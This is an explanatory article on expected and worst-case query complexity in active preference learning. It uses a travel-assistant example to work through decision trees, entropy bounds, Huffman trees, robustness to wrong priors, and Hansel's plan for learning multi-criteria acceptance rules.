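# Expected and worst-case query complexity in active preference learning

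## Counting the questions needed to learn a preference

Active preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, called the learner, finds out what a person wants by choosing which questions to ask. A question, or query, usually offers two options and asks which is better. The learner starts with a set of candidates, which are the preferences the person might have, and a list of permitted queries. Each answer rules out the candidates that would have produced a different answer, and the learner chooses its next query based on those that remain. In work on AI, a candidate is often a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher for more preferred outcomes.

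Expected query complexity is the average number of queries needed to learn a preference, weighted by the prior, which is the probability the learner assigns to each candidate preference before asking anything. Worst-case query complexity is the number needed for the hardest candidate. This counting problem predates its use in AI and is known as the optimal decision tree problem. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) lists medical diagnosis among the problem's applications, with tests in place of questions and diseases in place of preferences.

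### Why human answers are scarce

The number of questions matters because collecting answers takes money and effort. This is most visible in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good human-written responses. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a network that estimates the reward function. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the fine-tuned version, because without it the training would exploit errors in the reward model.

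Comparing two answers is much easier than writing a good one, so the pipeline relies on comparisons, but collecting them in bulk is still expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Vendors also have trouble finding and organising enough people. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that collection is even harder to scale when labels require expert judgement, as in medical assistance.

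Machine labels are a cheap substitute for human labels for some purposes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, the same number of labels cost $316 from people and $4 from a language model, and one of the four classifiers did better with the model's labels. But when the aim is to learn what people want, a language model's answer is only a guess at their preferences. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Vote Elicitation*, also mention reasons other than money to ask people fewer questions, including the effort of working out one's own preferences and the loss of privacy in revealing them.

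### A questioning tree for four candidates

Suppose a travel assistant must learn which one of four things its user cares about: price, speed, comfort or low emissions. The assistant can describe any two trips and ask which the user would take. If it offers a cheap, fast trip and a comfortable, low-emission one, the answer narrows the four candidates to two, and a second comparison identifies the right one.

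```
cheap and fast, or comfortable and clean?
|
|-- cheap and fast --> cheap, or fast?
|                      |-- cheap ---------> PRICE
|                      |-- fast ----------> SPEED
|
|-- comfortable -----> comfortable, or clean?
    and clean          |-- comfortable ---> COMFORT
                       |-- clean ---------> EMISSIONS
```

This is a questioning tree, a plan that fixes the next query for every sequence of answers so far. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, notes that any such adaptive strategy can be represented as a tree with queries at the branching points, answers along the branches and candidates at the tips. A candidate's depth is the number of queries on the path to it, which here is 2 for every candidate.

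A different plan checks the candidates one at a time. The assistant first asks the user to choose between a trip that is better only on price and one that is better on the other three criteria. If the user picks the cheaper trip, the assistant stops. Otherwise it tests speed in the same way and, if the user doesn't pick the faster trip, compares comfort with emissions. This plan identifies a price-minded user in one query, a speed-minded user in two, and the others in three.

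Write d(T, i) for the depth of candidate i in tree T, and p(i) for its prior probability. Then:

- worst-case query complexity = the minimum over all trees T of the largest d(T, i);
- expected query complexity = the minimum over all trees T of the sum of p(i) × d(T, i).

Szyfelbein's definitions have the same form, except that queries may have different costs and his average is an unweighted sum over candidates. This is equivalent to using a flat prior, which gives every candidate the same probability. Weighting by unequal probabilities matters when most of the prior probability is on a few candidates. The table compares a flat prior with one that gives price a probability of 0.7.

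| Candidate | Depth in the balanced tree | Depth in the chain | Flat prior | Concentrated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Comfort | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Emissions | 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Greatest depth | 2 | 3 | | |
| Average, flat prior | 2 | 2.25 | | |
| Average, concentrated prior | 2 | 1.5 | | |

Under the flat prior, the balanced tree minimizes both the average and the maximum number of questions. Under the concentrated prior, the chain has the lower average but the balanced tree has the lower maximum, so no plan minimizes both.

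### Lower bounds from log2 N and entropy

With yes-or-no answers, k queries can produce at most 2^k different sequences of answers. Telling N candidates apart requires a different sequence for each, so the worst-case query complexity is at least log2 N, rounded up to a whole number, however the questions are chosen. For four candidates, this lower bound is 2, whatever the prior.

The corresponding limit on the average is the entropy of the prior, a measure of its uncertainty in bits:

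H = the sum over candidates of p(i) × log2(1/p(i)).

For the flat prior, each term is 0.25 × 2, so H = 2, the same as log2 N. For the concentrated prior, the likely candidate contributes 0.7 × 0.515 and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322, so H is about 1.36. No plan can average fewer than 1.36 queries under that prior, and the chain's average of 1.5 is the optimum.

*Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) explains this limit. Every tree corresponds to a prior in which a candidate at depth d has probability 2^-d. For the chain, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The average number of queries equals the entropy of the actual prior, H, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual prior and the tree's prior, which is never negative. Under the concentrated prior, this divergence adds 0.14 queries for the chain and 0.64 for the balanced tree.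 When the learner may ask any yes-or-no question, Huffman's algorithm finds the best tree by repeatedly merging the two least likely candidates or groups and adding their probabilities, until a single group remains. The merges in reverse order give the questions. The average for this tree is always less than H + 1.

That upper limit can fail when the permitted questions are restricted. Suppose a traveller's budget is low, medium or high, with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and the learner may ask only whether the budget lies below some figure. The entropy is about 0.16 bits, but confirming "medium" takes two questions, one for each side. The average is therefore 1.99, so the very confident prior saves almost nothing over the worst case of two. If the learner may also ask "is it medium?", the average falls to 1.02. Dagan and colleagues use a more general version of this example to show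 that threshold questions alone cannot always come within one query of the entropy.

A low query count can still mean a lot of work for the person answering. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of asking a voter whether a is her favourite or she prefers b to c, which counts as one query but is disproportionately burdensome to answer. Restricting the query list also makes the best plan harder to compute. Szyfelbein reports that finding the best tree is NP-hard for both measures, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. His algorithm finds a tree that is within a factor of 3.65 × log2 N of the optimum for the worst case and 7.3 × log2 N for the flat-prior average. For a thousand candidates, the worst-case factor is about 36, which is too loose to show much about how close a given plan comes to the optimum in practice.

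### Averages over candidates, coin tosses and noise

Expected query complexity is the average number of questions needed to learn the preference of a person drawn at random from the learner's prior. A particular person may have to answer more questions than this average.

A learner can also randomize its queries. Suppose the travel assistant may check only one candidate at a time and does so in random order. A traveller's true candidate is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, which takes 1, 2, 3 or 3 queries respectively. The average is 2.25 queries for every traveller, without assuming a prior, although an unlucky order still takes three.

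Noise in the answers is a different source of chance, because the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. The usual description is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B))).

If the rewards are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not absolute levels. They also observe that the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one reward function, when in practice annotators differ in values, attention and expertise. RLHF Book's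 *Lecture 8* adds that the single reward number also reflects how the comparison was framed.

When answers are noisy, a single reply cannot rule out a candidate with certainty, so the learner needs more replies to reach a chosen level of confidence. Zhao and Jun therefore require a strategy to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem that fits their assumptions, where δ is a small permitted chance of failure. This probability comes from the noise in the answers, not from averaging over people, and a learner can meet the requirement without a prior.

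### What the learner has to find out

So far the learner's goal has been to identify the exact reward function among the candidates. This makes sense for a short list, but rewards often vary continuously, and a finite number of yes-or-no answers is not enough to identify an arbitrary real number. The natural goal is then to find a reward function within some tolerance of the true one. Suppose a traveller values an hour saved at between $0 and $160, and an error of $5 is acceptable. The learner has to place the value in an interval no wider than $10. It takes 16 such intervals to cover the range, so the learner needs at least four queries to guarantee this, and repeated halving needs exactly four.

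Zhao and Jun instead aim for a model that correctly predicts the sign of every comparison, meaning which response people prefer in each pair from a collection. This can be easier than estimating rewards closely, since a rough estimate is enough when the difference in reward is large. It can also be harder, since two responses that are almost tied require great precision. An exact tie would have no sign to learn, so Zhao and Jun assume that the smallest difference is above zero.

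Often the least demanding goal is to make a good decision. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) group candidates into regions where the same action would succeed, and stop asking questions once all remaining candidates lie within one region. For example, if someone looking for a film would be happy with any horror film, there is no need to ask which one they prefer. Identifying the exact candidate is the special case in which each candidate has its own region.

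The number of queries needed can depend on the goal, as the travel assistant shows. Suppose it only has to book either a train or a flight, and the train suits a traveller who cares about emissions while the flight suits the other three. Asking the traveller to compare a low-emission trip with one that is better in every other respect is enough to choose the booking. The expected and worst-case query complexities are therefore both 1, whereas identifying the exact candidate took two queries under the flat prior.

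Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, describe a learner that needs to know only whether the true candidate is the last one on a list. Each query can test only one candidate. With 100 equally likely candidates, testing the last one settles the question in one query, whereas identifying the exact candidate takes 50.5 queries on average and 99 at worst. This gap grows without limit as candidates are added. Generalised binary search, a common greedy rule, picks the query that eliminates the most probability in expectation. All 100 queries tie by that standard, so the rule may leave the one useful query until late. Golovin and colleagues conclude that the rule for choosing queries has to take account of the decision the learner needs to make.

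Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward model by its decisions alone. Suppose three responses to a prompt are ranked first, second and third. A model that identifies the best one has no regret, meaning its choice loses no value, even if it cannot distinguish the second from the third. Someone who uses only the top response loses nothing, but reinforcement learning adjusts a language model according to the scores of all the responses it produces, so the order of the second and third matters there.

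### Adaptive and fixed lists of queries

A questioning tree is adaptive because each query may depend on earlier answers, whereas a fixed list is written before any answers are known. For four travellers, a fixed list of two queries can match the balanced tree. Every traveller chooses first between cheap-and-fast and comfortable-and-clean, then between cheap-and-comfortable and fast-and-clean. The two answers identify the candidate.

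The gap can be large when the choice of queries is narrower. To find the value of an hour saved, the learner offers a trip that is an hour shorter and costs some amount more. An adaptive learner halves the range each time, so it needs four queries to find the right interval among 16. A fixed list needs 15 queries, one for each boundary between the intervals. If everyone answers the fixed list in full, everyone answers the same number of queries, so the average equals the maximum and a concentrated prior cannot lower the average without also lowering the maximum. The chain averages 1.5 queries because most travellers stop after the first answer.

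Large-scale data collection usually sits between these extremes. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select a whole batch of comparisons for the information it should yield about the reward model, and others that choose each comparison based on the uncertainty remaining after the last. The usual practice is to draw pairs at random. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call random pairing inefficient when the annotation budget is tight, and report significantly better results from a Swiss-style tournament that pairs responses by how much information a comparison is likely to give. How adaptively a developer can choose comparisons depends partly on the contract. In Lambert's six-week example, labels arrive in weekly batches, which leaves about five chances to revise the questions based on earlier answers.

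## Eight candidate reward functions and any yes-or-no question

With four candidates, the chain saved half a question on average under the concentrated prior and added one question to the worst case. Both differences grow with the number of candidates. Suppose the travel assistant has eight candidate reward functions, r1 to r8, each of which weighs price, speed, comfort and emissions differently. It may ask any yes-or-no question about which one is the user's, for instance whether it is one of r1, r4 and r7. Few users could answer that directly, so assume that the assistant can always describe two trips that split the candidates in the same way. The assistant then has 127 different questions to choose from, one for each way of splitting eight candidates into two groups.

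Under a flat prior, the best plan is to keep halving the list. The first answer leaves four candidates, the second leaves two and the third leaves one, so every candidate has depth 3. The lower bounds from the previous section, log2 N and the entropy, are also 3. The expected and worst-case query complexities are therefore both 3.

### Huffman's tree for a concentrated prior

Now let the prior probabilities of r1 to r8 be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/128. Huffman's procedure builds the tree from the bottom up in seven merges.

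| Merge | Groups joined | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r7 with r8 | 1/64 |
| 2 | r6 with r7–r8 | 1/32 |
| 3 | r5 with r6–r8 | 1/16 |
| 4 | r4 with r5–r8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | r3 with r4–r8 | 1/4 |
| 6 | r2 with r3–r8 | 1/2 |
| 7 | r1 with r2–r8 | 1 |

In the finished tree, the assistant asks "is it r1?", then "is it r2?", and so on through "is it r7?". A user whose reward function is r1 answers one question, while a user with r7 or r8 answers seven.

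Each merge adds one question for everyone in the merged group, so the average number of questions is the sum of the right-hand column, 127/64 or about 1.98. This equals the entropy of the prior, because every probability is a power of one half, so no tree can have a lower average. The average is just over one question lower than in the flat case, but one user in eight answers more than three questions and one in 64 answers seven.

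David Huffman published the procedure in 1952, in a paper since reprinted as *A method for the construction of minimum-redundancy codes* (2006). He wanted the shortest code for a message, where common letters get short codewords. Each codeword records the answers along one path of the tree. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Huffman code* notes that when several groups tie for least likely, the choice between them can change the individual depths but never the average. For example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 can give depths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 or of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both trees average 2.2 questions, so choosing the second lowers the worst case from 4 to 3 without changing the average.

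Building the tree from the top, by always asking the question that splits the probability most evenly, can waste questions. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh give an example with eight outcomes, four with probability 0.24 and four with probability 0.01. The first two questions can each divide the probability exactly in half but leave a likely outcome paired with an unlikely one, so the third question provides little information. Every outcome then takes three questions. Huffman's tree puts three of the likely outcomes at depth 2, the fourth at depth 3 and all the unlikely ones at depth 5, for an average of 2.36 questions against an entropy of 2.24 bits.

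### What a cap on the worst case costs

A developer may be unwilling to ask anyone seven questions, and can then cap the depth of the tree. Finding the tree with the lowest average number of questions under such a cap is the length-limited Huffman problem. The package-merge algorithm solves it exactly, in a number of steps proportional to the number of candidates times the cap. The best trees for the concentrated prior over eight candidates are as follows.

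| Most questions allowed | Depths of r1 to r8 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 1.98 |

Allowing a fourth question lowers the average by 0.75, but allowing a seventh lowers it by less than 0.02. A cap of 4 therefore achieves about three quarters of the saving possible with the prior and avoids the longest sessions.

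Compared with the uncapped tree, a cap of 4 adds one question for each user with r2 or r3, who together make up three eighths of the population. Users with r5 to r8 answer between one and three fewer questions, but they are only one sixteenth of the population, so the average rises even though the longest path is three questions shorter.

### Relative entropy as the cost of a wrong prior

These averages all assume that the prior is right. If the assistant uses the uncapped tree but the eight reward functions are equally common, it asks an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8 = 4.375 questions. It would have needed only three if it had ignored its prior and treated the eight as equally likely.

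The excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section, also called relative entropy. To derive it, let p(i) be the true probability of candidate i, d(i) its depth and q(i) = 2^-d(i) its probability in the tree's prior. Since d(i) = log2(1/q(i)),

average = the sum of p(i) × log2(1/q(i))
= the sum of p(i) × log2(1/p(i)) + the sum of p(i) × log2(p(i)/q(i)).

The first sum is the entropy of the true prior. The second is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, which is the average number of extra questions needed when the tree is built for q but the truth is p. Here p(i) is always 1/8, so each term of the second sum is (d(i) − 3)/8. The terms add up to 11/8, or 1.375, the difference between 4.375 and 3. If the assumed probabilities are not powers of one half, the tree can fit them only approximately, and rounding the depths up adds less than one more question.

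An assistant that assumes a flat prior when the concentrated one is true averages 3 questions instead of 1.98. With eight candidates, this loss of 1.02 questions is not much smaller than the loss from the opposite mistake. The difference is much larger with 1,000 candidates. If their assumed probabilities keep halving in the same way, Huffman's tree averages just under two questions if the prior is right and about 500 if all candidates are equally likely. Splitting the list in half with each question never takes more than 10. Wrongly assuming the concentrated prior can therefore add about 490 questions on average, compared with about eight for wrongly assuming the flat one.

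A prior that gives a candidate zero probability makes the relative entropy infinite. A tree built from such a prior has no branch for that candidate, so the assistant either reaches the wrong conclusion or runs out of planned questions.

Developers can rebuild the tree as they learn more about their users, but small revisions to the prior often leave the best tree unchanged. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes Huffman's procedure as picking the prior closest to the developers' estimate, measured by relative entropy, among those whose probabilities are all powers of one half. Developers need a new tree only when their updated estimate is closer to a different prior of that kind.

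### Mixing the assumed prior with a flat one

A simple safeguard is to build the tree for a blend of the assumed prior and a flat one. Let a(i) be the assumed probability of candidate i among N candidates, and set

m(i) = a(i)/2 + 1/(2N).

Give each candidate a depth of log2(1/m(i)), rounded up to a whole number. A tree with these depths always exists, because the sum of 2^-depth over all candidates is at most 1. Two inequalities then do the work:

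- m(i) is at least a(i)/2, so log2(1/m(i)) is at most log2(1/a(i)) + 1. Mixing adds no more than one question for any candidate, compared with applying the same rounding to the assumed prior alone.
- m(i) is at least 1/(2N), so log2(1/m(i)) is at most log2 N + 1. No candidate's depth exceeds this figure, rounded up, however small its assumed probability.

For the list of 1,000 candidates in which each probability is half the one before, the worst case falls from 999 questions to 11, while the average rises from just under two to at most three.

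The weights need not be equal. If the assumed prior has weight w, mixing adds at most log2(1/w) questions before rounding, and the worst case is at most log2 N + log2(1/(1 − w)). A weight of 0.9 adds at most about 0.15 of a question, but it raises the limit on the worst case to about 3.3 questions above log2 N.

Applying Huffman's procedure to the half-and-half blend gives depths of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The table compares this tree with the earlier ones in three situations. In the last, the assumed prior has the order backwards, so r8 is the most common reward function and r1 and r2 are the rarest.

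| Tree | Most questions | Average if the prior is right | Average if the truth is flat | Average if the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Uncapped Huffman | 7 | 1.98 | 4.38 | 6.51 |
| Cap of 4 | 4 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| Half-and-half blend | 4 | 2.31 | 3.25 | 3.92 |

The capped and blended trees have the same worst case. When the prior is right, the capped tree needs 0.06 fewer questions on average, since by definition it has the lowest average among trees of that depth. The blended tree needs 0.25 fewer on average if all eight candidates are in fact equally likely. Neither matches the balanced tree when the prior is badly wrong, so a developer who expects that is better off ignoring the prior.

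### Yao's principle

The assistant could also draw its tree at random, so that no particular user is certain to get the long path. Yao's minimax principle sets the limit on what this can achieve. For a finite list of candidates and trees, these two quantities are equal:

- the average number of questions for the hardest candidate, under the randomised plan that makes this number smallest;
- the expected query complexity under the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes this number largest.

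A randomised plan chooses a tree at random. Under a flat prior over eight candidates, every tree averages at least 3 questions, so every randomised plan does too, and at least one candidate must need 3 or more on average. Randomising therefore cannot bring the hardest candidate's average below 3, and the balanced tree already achieves 3 without any randomness.

With three candidates, randomising helps. Every fixed tree has a worst case of 2, because the first question singles out one candidate and a second must separate the other two. If the assistant picks the first candidate to test at random, each candidate takes one question a third of the time and two otherwise. The average is 5/3, or about 1.67, for every user, which is also the expected query complexity under a flat prior. The random-order plan for four travellers in the previous section works the same way. Its average of 2.25 is the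 best possible when the assistant may test only one candidate at a time.

When the learner can ask any question, the flat prior is always the least favourable, because relabelling the candidates doesn't change the problem. Restricting the questions can change this. In the earlier example of a budget that is low, medium or high, with only threshold questions available, identifying a medium budget takes two questions in every tree. The expected query complexity is 1.67 under a flat prior but rises towards its maximum of 2 as the prior becomes certain of "medium", so the least favourable prior is the most confident one.

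### How few kinds of question are enough

Huffman's procedure may call for any of the 127 yes-or-no questions about eight candidates, and the number of possible questions roughly doubles with each candidate added. Dagan and colleagues proved that a much smaller set is enough to keep the learner's average number of questions within one of the entropy, whatever the prior. They put the candidates in a fixed order and allowed two kinds of question, "does it come before candidate c?" and "is it candidate c?". For N candidates this makes 2N − 3 different questions, or 13 for the eight reward functions. With only the first kind, the average is guaranteed to stay within two questions of the entropy.

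In their method, the learner asks directly about the most likely remaining candidate if its probability is at least 0.3. Otherwise, it asks the threshold question that divides the probability most evenly. After each answer, it rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and repeats. For the concentrated prior over eight reward functions, this reproduces Huffman's tree, because the leading candidate always has a rescaled probability of one half. For the flat prior, the learner halves the list twice and then tests one of the last two candidates, for three questions in all. The method matches the optimum in both cases while choosing from about a tenth of the possible yes-or-no questions.

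This guarantee requires the equality questions, for the same reason that the budget example needed "is it medium?" A confident prior could favour any candidate, so the list must contain an equality question for each one. In general, if a list keeps the average number of questions within r of the entropy, for a whole number r, it must let the learner confirm any candidate in at most r questions.

If the learner can use more questions to confirm a candidate, it can work from a much shorter list of possible questions. For example, a million candidates might vary along two attributes, with 1,000 levels of each. Testing the candidates in a single order requires a list of nearly two million different questions. If the learner instead asks threshold and equality questions about one attribute at a time, a list of 3,994 is enough, and the average number of questions it asks stays within two of the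 entropy.

Matching Huffman's tree exactly for every prior requires a much longer list of questions. Dagan and colleagues showed that the necessary list grows roughly as 1.25^N. For 100 candidates, that is about five billion questions, compared with 197 for the guarantee of entropy plus one. Their lower bound covered infinitely many values of N but not all of them. *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (Filmus and Mehalel, 2021) established the growth rate for every N and extended the result to questions with more than two answers. With three possible answers, the base rises from 1.25 to about 1.38. For preference learning, saving the last fraction of a question hardly justifies such a long list. A more serious problem is that the learner may have no pair of options that separates one reward function from all the others. An assistant that can only show trips is limited to the splits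 those trips produce.

### Priors over an ordered scale

Relative entropy does not depend on how close a wrong guess was to the true value. If the learner expects an hour saved to be worth $40, and its prior gives $45 and $150 the same probability, then the prior is equally wrong by this measure whichever of the two is the true value. But a learner that searches along a scale should need far fewer queries to correct its guess if the true value is $45.

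*Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case as a search through a sorted list. Each query names an item, and the answer reveals whether the target is that item, an earlier one or a later one. The paper measures the prior's error by the earth mover's distance, η. To calculate η, each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the distance it moves, and η is the smallest total that turns the assumed prior into the true one. Moving a probability of 0.1 by one place gives η = 0.1, and moving it by 100 places gives η = 10.

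A learner that trusts its prior queries the median of the remaining probability each time. If the prior is right, this takes at most H + 1 queries on average, where H is the prior's entropy in bits. If the prior is wrong, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the length of the list. Searching outwards from the single most likely item does not solve this problem. For example, if the target is equally likely to lie one quarter or three quarters of the way along the list, the entropy is one bit, but any starting point is far from at least one of the two positions, so the average number of queries still grows with the logarithm of the length.

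Dinitz and colleagues' method alternates between trusting the prior and checking for near misses. In stage 0 the learner makes one median query, in stage 1 two, in stage 2 four, and so on. At the end of each stage it checks a stretch at either end of the remaining range, and these stretches grow from 2 places to 4, 16 and 256. The ends are the natural places to look. Repeated median queries leave a range to which the prior gave little probability, so if the prior was only slightly off, the target should lie just inside the border. The average number of queries is at most

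4H + 8 × max(log2 η + 2, 1) + 8,

where H is the entropy of the true prior. Doubling the error therefore adds at most eight queries to the guarantee. The constants are too large for short lists. Even with a perfect prior and an entropy of one bit, the formula gives 20, which is what plain halving needs for a million items. Its value is in showing that the cost grows with the logarithm of the error.

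Dinitz and colleagues use Yao's principle to prove that no method can avoid that growth. They suppose that the assumed prior is uniform over η places, but the target is always at one particular place among them. The true distribution has zero entropy, but the learner doesn't know which place that is. Averaged over the possible places, the search is as hard as one under a uniform prior, which takes on the order of log2 η queries.

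They also tested the half-and-half blend, running median search on the mixed prior. In a simulation with about 200,000 items, the assumed prior was a narrow bell curve and the true one was the same curve shifted along the scale. With no shift, trusting the prior worked best. A small shift made it worse than plain halving, while the blend and the alternating method deteriorated gradually. Another test used records of which users answered questions on three Stack Exchange websites, with earlier activity as the prior for later activity. There the blend was only marginally better than trusting the prior. The alternating method saved 20 to 25 per cent of comparisons on two of the sites and was about 10 per cent worse than trusting the prior on the third. The blend's results were probably weaker because it spreads its protection against a wrong prior evenly over the whole list, including places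 far from the prediction.

A learner may also have several priors and not know which to believe. Dinitz and colleagues extend the method to m priors. Their guarantee depends on the best prior and is larger than the single-prior guarantee by a factor of about log2 m.

Dinitz and Dong (2026), in *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions*, extend the approach to branching structures, where each query names a point and the answer gives the direction of the target. Their query bound grows as H + k × log2 η, where k, the pathwidth, measures how far the structure is from a single line. To protect against a useless prior, they suggest running a plain search in parallel and stopping when either succeeds, which takes at most twice as many queries as the shorter search alone.

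Dinitz and Dong tested the hedged search on two road networks and two artificial trees, with between about 115,000 and 1.05 million points. With a perfect prior, it took 22 to 32 per cent more queries than a search that trusted the prior. It still took more when a quarter of the predicted locations were wrong, but fewer once half were wrong, though the difference on the US road network was then only 14.75 queries against 14.87. With every predicted location wrong, it took 19 to 25 per cent fewer. The true prior in these tests was uniform over half of the points, so knowing it perfectly removes only one bit of uncertainty. Dinitz and Dong did not test a search that ignored the prior, which might have done as well as the hedged one.

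## An acceptance rule over four criteria

The assistant in the previous section could split its eight candidates in any way. Most learners have to choose from a fixed list of queries, and the list affects how many they need on average and in the worst case. Ersek Uyanık computed both numbers for one such problem, learning when a person finds an option acceptable, in the doctoral thesis *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (University of Mons, 2023).

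Suppose a trip is either good or bad on each of four criteria: price, speed, comfort and emissions. The traveller accepts a trip if the criteria on which it is good form a sufficient set. The traveller's rule is the full list of sufficient sets. The only condition on this list is that adding a criterion to a sufficient set must leave it sufficient, because making a trip better should not make it unacceptable. Bouyssou and Marchant worked out the theory of such rules in 2007 under the name "non-compensatory sorting model".

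Many of these rules cannot be written as a list of weights with a threshold. For example, a traveller might accept any trip that is good on both price and speed, or on both comfort and emissions, while no other pair is enough. If weights and a threshold could describe this rule, the weights for price and speed would add up to at least the threshold, and so would the weights for comfort and emissions. All four would then add up to at least twice the threshold, so at least one of two other pairs, price and comfort or speed and emissions, would also reach it, which contradicts the rule.

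Each query is about one set of criteria. To ask about {price, comfort}, the assistant describes a trip with the best possible price and comfort and the worst possible speed and emissions, and asks whether the traveller would take it. There are 16 sets and so 16 queries, including one for the empty set, where the trip is the worst possible on all four criteria.

An answer about one set also settles others. A "yes" to {price, comfort} means that every larger set containing both criteria is also sufficient. A "no" means that {price}, {comfort} and the empty set are also insufficient. Either answer settles four of the 16 sets, including {price, comfort} itself.

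There are 168 possible rules for four criteria. Since log2 168 is 7.39, every plan needs at least 7.39 queries on average under a flat prior and at least eight in the worst case. The number of rules rises to 7,581 with five criteria and to about 2.4 trillion with seven. Ersek Uyanık assumes that the traveller's answers are correct and that the assistant already knows one clearly good and one clearly bad level on each criterion. She finds the exact boundary between good and bad separately, by repeated halving.

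### Hansel chains and the worst case

In 1966 Hansel published a plan that achieves the lowest possible worst case. It arranges the sets in chains, where each set in a chain adds one criterion to the set before it. For price, speed and comfort, the chains are:

- the empty set, {comfort}, {speed, comfort}, {price, speed, comfort};
- {speed}, {price, speed};
- {price}, {price, comfort}.

The assistant starts with the two short chains, which take at most two queries each. The answers settle part of the long chain. If {speed} is sufficient, so is {speed, comfort}, and if it is insufficient, so is the empty set. The answer for {price, comfort} likewise settles either the full set or {comfort}. Hansel proved that, for any three neighbouring sets in a longer chain, the answer for a set in a shorter chain always settles one of the two outer sets. The unsettled sets in a chain are always next to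 each other, so at most two remain when the assistant reaches it. Three criteria therefore take at most six queries, two for each chain.

Four criteria give two chains of one set, three chains of three sets and one chain of five sets. The assistant asks at most one query in each single-set chain and at most two in each of the other four chains, for a total of at most ten.

No plan can guarantee fewer than ten. Suppose the traveller accepts any trip that is good on at least three criteria. If the assistant never asks about one of the four sets of three, its answers also fit a rule in which that set is insufficient. If it never asks about one of the six pairs, its answers also fit a rule in which that pair is sufficient. It therefore has to ask about all ten sets. For n criteria, the same argument gives a minimum of

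C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k criteria and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. Hansel's plan never exceeds this number.

### The best average under a flat prior

Ersek Uyanık ran Hansel's plan on every possible rule for up to six criteria. She also worked out by hand the lowest average any plan can achieve for up to four criteria.

| Criteria | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
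|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible queries | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Possible rules | 6 | 20 | 168 | 7,581 | 7,828,354 |
| log2 of the number of rules | 2.58 | 4.32 | 7.39 | 12.89 | 22.90 |
| Most queries, Hansel's plan | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Average, Hansel's plan | 2.67 | 4.70 | 7.90 | 14.50 | 25.17 |
| Lowest possible average | 2.67 | 4.55 | 7.65 | not known | not known |

The tree for four criteria is too large to search in full, but the entropy bound, which is log2 M for M equally likely rules, rules out parts of it. Asking first about a pair of criteria divides the 168 rules into 84 and 84, so at least 6.39 more queries are needed on average. Asking about a single criterion divides them into 20 and 148, which raises the bound to 6.86, and asking about the empty set divides them into 1 and 167, which raises it to 7.34. The best continuation after a pair needs 6.65 queries on average.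 This is below the other two bounds, so every optimal tree starts with a pair.

The best tree uses 1,286 queries in total over the 168 rules, or 7.65 on average. (One table in the thesis misprints the total as 1,268.) Like Hansel's plan, it needs at most ten queries for any rule, but it needs all ten for far fewer rules.

| Queries needed | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, Hansel's plan | 4 | 16 | 43 | 52 | 35 | 18 |
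| Rules, best average | 0 | 14 | 60 | 68 | 22 | 4 |

Four is the fewest rules that can require ten queries under a plan that never exceeds ten. "Any two of four" and "any three of four" both need ten. For each, the last query must separate it from another rule that differs on a single set of criteria, and that rule also takes ten queries.

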